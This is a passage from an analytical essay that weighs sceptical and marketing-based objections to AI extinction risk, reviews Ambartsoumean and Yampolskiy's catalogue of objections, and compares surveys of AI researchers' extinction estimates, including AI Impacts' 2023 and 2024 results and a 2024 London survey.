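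The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, written by more than 100 experts under Bengio's chairmanship, treats competition as a reason AI risks are hard to manage rather than as a separate risk. It divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and counts loss of control as a malfunction. It says that the pace of development can push companies to put speed before safety, and that companies have reasons to keep important information to themselves. Someone who thinks loss of control is impossible could accept these claims about companies, because the same pressures would make ordinary malfunctions harder to prevent.

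### Catalogues of sceptical arguments

None of these works sets out the incentive argument and answers it. An answer would most likely appear in a catalogue of objections, and the longest is *AI Risk Skepticism*, by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023). They collected objections from scores of articles, interviews and papers, and sorted them "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", so they count a sceptical argument as a mistake before examining it. They do distinguish sceptics, who accept that there is some risk and want more research, from denialists, who dismiss the risk.

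The headings in Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's paper cover claims such as that superintelligence is far away, that it is impossible or that people will stay in control. The market argument has no heading of its own, but parts of it appear under several others. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, found it hard to imagine people putting AI into widespread use before they had tested it thoroughly. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that some faults appear only once a product is in use, and that developers may want to bring it to market quickly. They also remind those who rely on regulation that laws against hacking, computer viruses and spam have worked poorly. The warning is reasonable, but a few large, identifiable companies are much easier to regulate than thousands of anonymous spammers.

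The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah comes closest to premise 1. In 2019 he put the chance of things going well by default at 90%. He argued that a country can use nuclear weapons to threaten somebody else, whereas if AI destroys humanity, "that affects you too". Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that nuclear war also threatens both sides, and that autonomous weapons could hurt one side and spare the other. Their point about nuclear war is good, since governments built those arsenals despite the danger to themselves. Their point about autonomous weapons is not relevant to extinction, because a weapon that spares its owner has not killed everyone.

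Shah also doubted that developers would race ahead without thinking about safety. In reply, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy grant that no benefit would outweigh humanity's survival, but say that whoever sacrifices safety will probably make more progress. This is nearly a prisoner's dilemma, but they don't explain why people who agree that survival comes first would still sacrifice safety.

The catalogue answers several separate remarks reasonably, but it is not fair to the market argument as a whole. An optimist who relies on customers, courts and the developer's own fear of death expects each to help when another fails. The catalogue answers them in different chapters, so it never tests that combination. Swoboda and colleagues treat the sceptics they discuss more carefully, setting out each argument's premises before criticising them, but they cover the checkpoints argument and not the one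 about dead customers.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also pass on a suggestion that helps explain such gaps. People who find the opening arguments for AI risk unconvincing stop reading, so most of those who study the later arguments already believe in the risk. They may then be reassured that nearly everyone who knows the later arguments agrees with them. As a result, a good objection to the opening arguments could go unanswered for years.

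### The charge that warnings are marketing

Other critics think AI companies warn about extinction because doing so helps them sell products or shape regulation. LeCun has made this charge for years, and three journalists made versions of it within ten days of Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026.

Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories of rogue agents and disaster "generate press and impress potential investors", and that the environmental damage AI companies do is the greater threat. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, accuses the companies of using unproven warnings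 to justify restrictions on smaller rivals while seeking more influence over regulation themselves.

AI companies may have commercial reasons to talk about extinction. An investor might think that a product powerful enough to end the world could also automate ordinary office work. Warnings that lead to strict rules may also suit large companies, which can afford lawyers and safety tests that would bankrupt small ones. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By late 2023, when he had a successful product to sell, he said he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct. If talk of extinction sold products, he would have had more reason to continue it then, although a cynic could conclude that he had used the fear while it was useful and then dropped it.

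The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote about the ascended economy in 2016, replied in October to the charge that concern about AI safety is a corporate plot. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) gives three reasons for thinking the charge false: experts outside the companies are just as worried, the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

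His examples of worried outsiders include Bengio and Hinton. He says neither was affiliated with a major AI company. This is misleading about Hinton, who worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to warn people about AI. But a resignation is hard to explain as marketing for the employer. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the post in which Coxon wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." Coxon added that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private.

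Alexander argues that the worry came first, citing a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion among Dario Amodei, Yudkowsky and others about how to deal with the danger. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei hired a lawyer named Page Hedley to advise on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would work with an international body to avoid a catastrophic arms race. According to Hedley, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

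This history is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the fear of extinction to sell products, but weaker evidence that they never take advantage of it. A chief executive who sincerely believes in the danger can still profit from the fear, and may prefer the regulations that hurt rivals most. Alexander calls the stories "clearly false", which is too strong for this milder version of Ahmed's charge.

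Even if every executive had bad motives, that would not show that the danger was small. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious. If companies would be equally likely to warn of it whether or not it was serious, their warnings should leave that estimate at 10%. If they would be twice as likely to warn when it was serious, the estimate should rise to about 18%. It should fall only if they would be less likely to warn when the danger was serious than when it was not.

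Exposing a motive shows at most that people should ignore AI companies' opinions and look at other evidence, such as experiments on AI models and records of what agents have done. The same applies to reassurances. LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion, according to Alexander, so he too has a financial interest in what the public believes, but that doesn't make him wrong.

The marketing charge also fits poorly with premise 2, although critics of AI risk sometimes use both. If talk of catastrophe attracts investors, they are rewarding companies for seeming dangerous, which would be a reason to expect less correction from the market.

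### What researchers say when asked

Surveys reach many researchers who have no company to promote. AI Impacts, the research project that Katja Grace leads, has run the best-known series since 2016. In 2023 it asked what probability researchers put on future AI advances leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It put this question to some respondents and gave the rest one of two variants, choosing at random. The table compares the results with those of two surveys from 2024:

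| Survey | Researchers | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | Probability that AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Same survey | The same, but caused by people's inability to control advanced AI | Median 10% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Same survey | The same as the first question, but within 100 years | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 | Probability that AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | More than half said at least 10% |
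| University College London, 2024 | 4,260 | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% named existential risk |

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2023 survey results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. AI Impacts reports the 2024 results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and Alexander reports that 72% of respondents wanted safety research to be given higher priority.

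The 2023 medians can't all be right. Extinction because people lost control of AI is only one kind of extinction from AI, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet the group asked the narrower question gave a median twice as high, perhaps because mentioning loss of control made the danger easier to imagine. The numbers are rough impressions, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* also says there is little reason to consider them highly reliable forecasts.

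Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported critics' complaint that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI might cause it. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), who ran the London survey, argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had a special ability to predict the future and hides how uncertain they are. They asked an open question instead, and the most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%), while 4% named alignment and control. Asked a separate question, 87% said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks or that the two were balanced.

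The 3% figure is compatible with the medians of 5% and 10%. A researcher could take extinction seriously and still name misinformation as the biggest worry because it is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues found that few researchers named extinction as their biggest worry, but did not ask how likely the others thought it was.

People who worry about AI may also be more willing to answer surveys about it. AI Impacts tried to prevent this bias in 2023 by writing to about 20,000 researchers, paying those who took part and leaving risk out of the invitation. About 15% responded. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and so can't have been committed campaigners, also gave a median of 5%, which is the best evidence against a large bias. O'Donovan and colleagues wrote to 99,516 researchers and report a response rate of 7.6%, but that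 counts everyone who started the survey. Their final analysis included 4,260 people, about 4% of those contacted.

Researchers gave all these answers at least two years ago, before the breaches of 2026. In November, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI. Someone could want that because of job losses or cyberattacks without expecting extinction.

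None of the surveys that asked for a probability separates extinction from disempowerment, and none isolates the role of incentives. Suppose one researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that alignment will prove very difficult, and a 10% chance that companies would then go ahead anyway. A second researcher who reverses those figures would also answer 5%, although the first largely accepts the incentive argument and the second largely rejects it. To tell them apart, a survey would have to ask for the probability if companies compete as they do now, and again if all of them had to follow the same safety rules.
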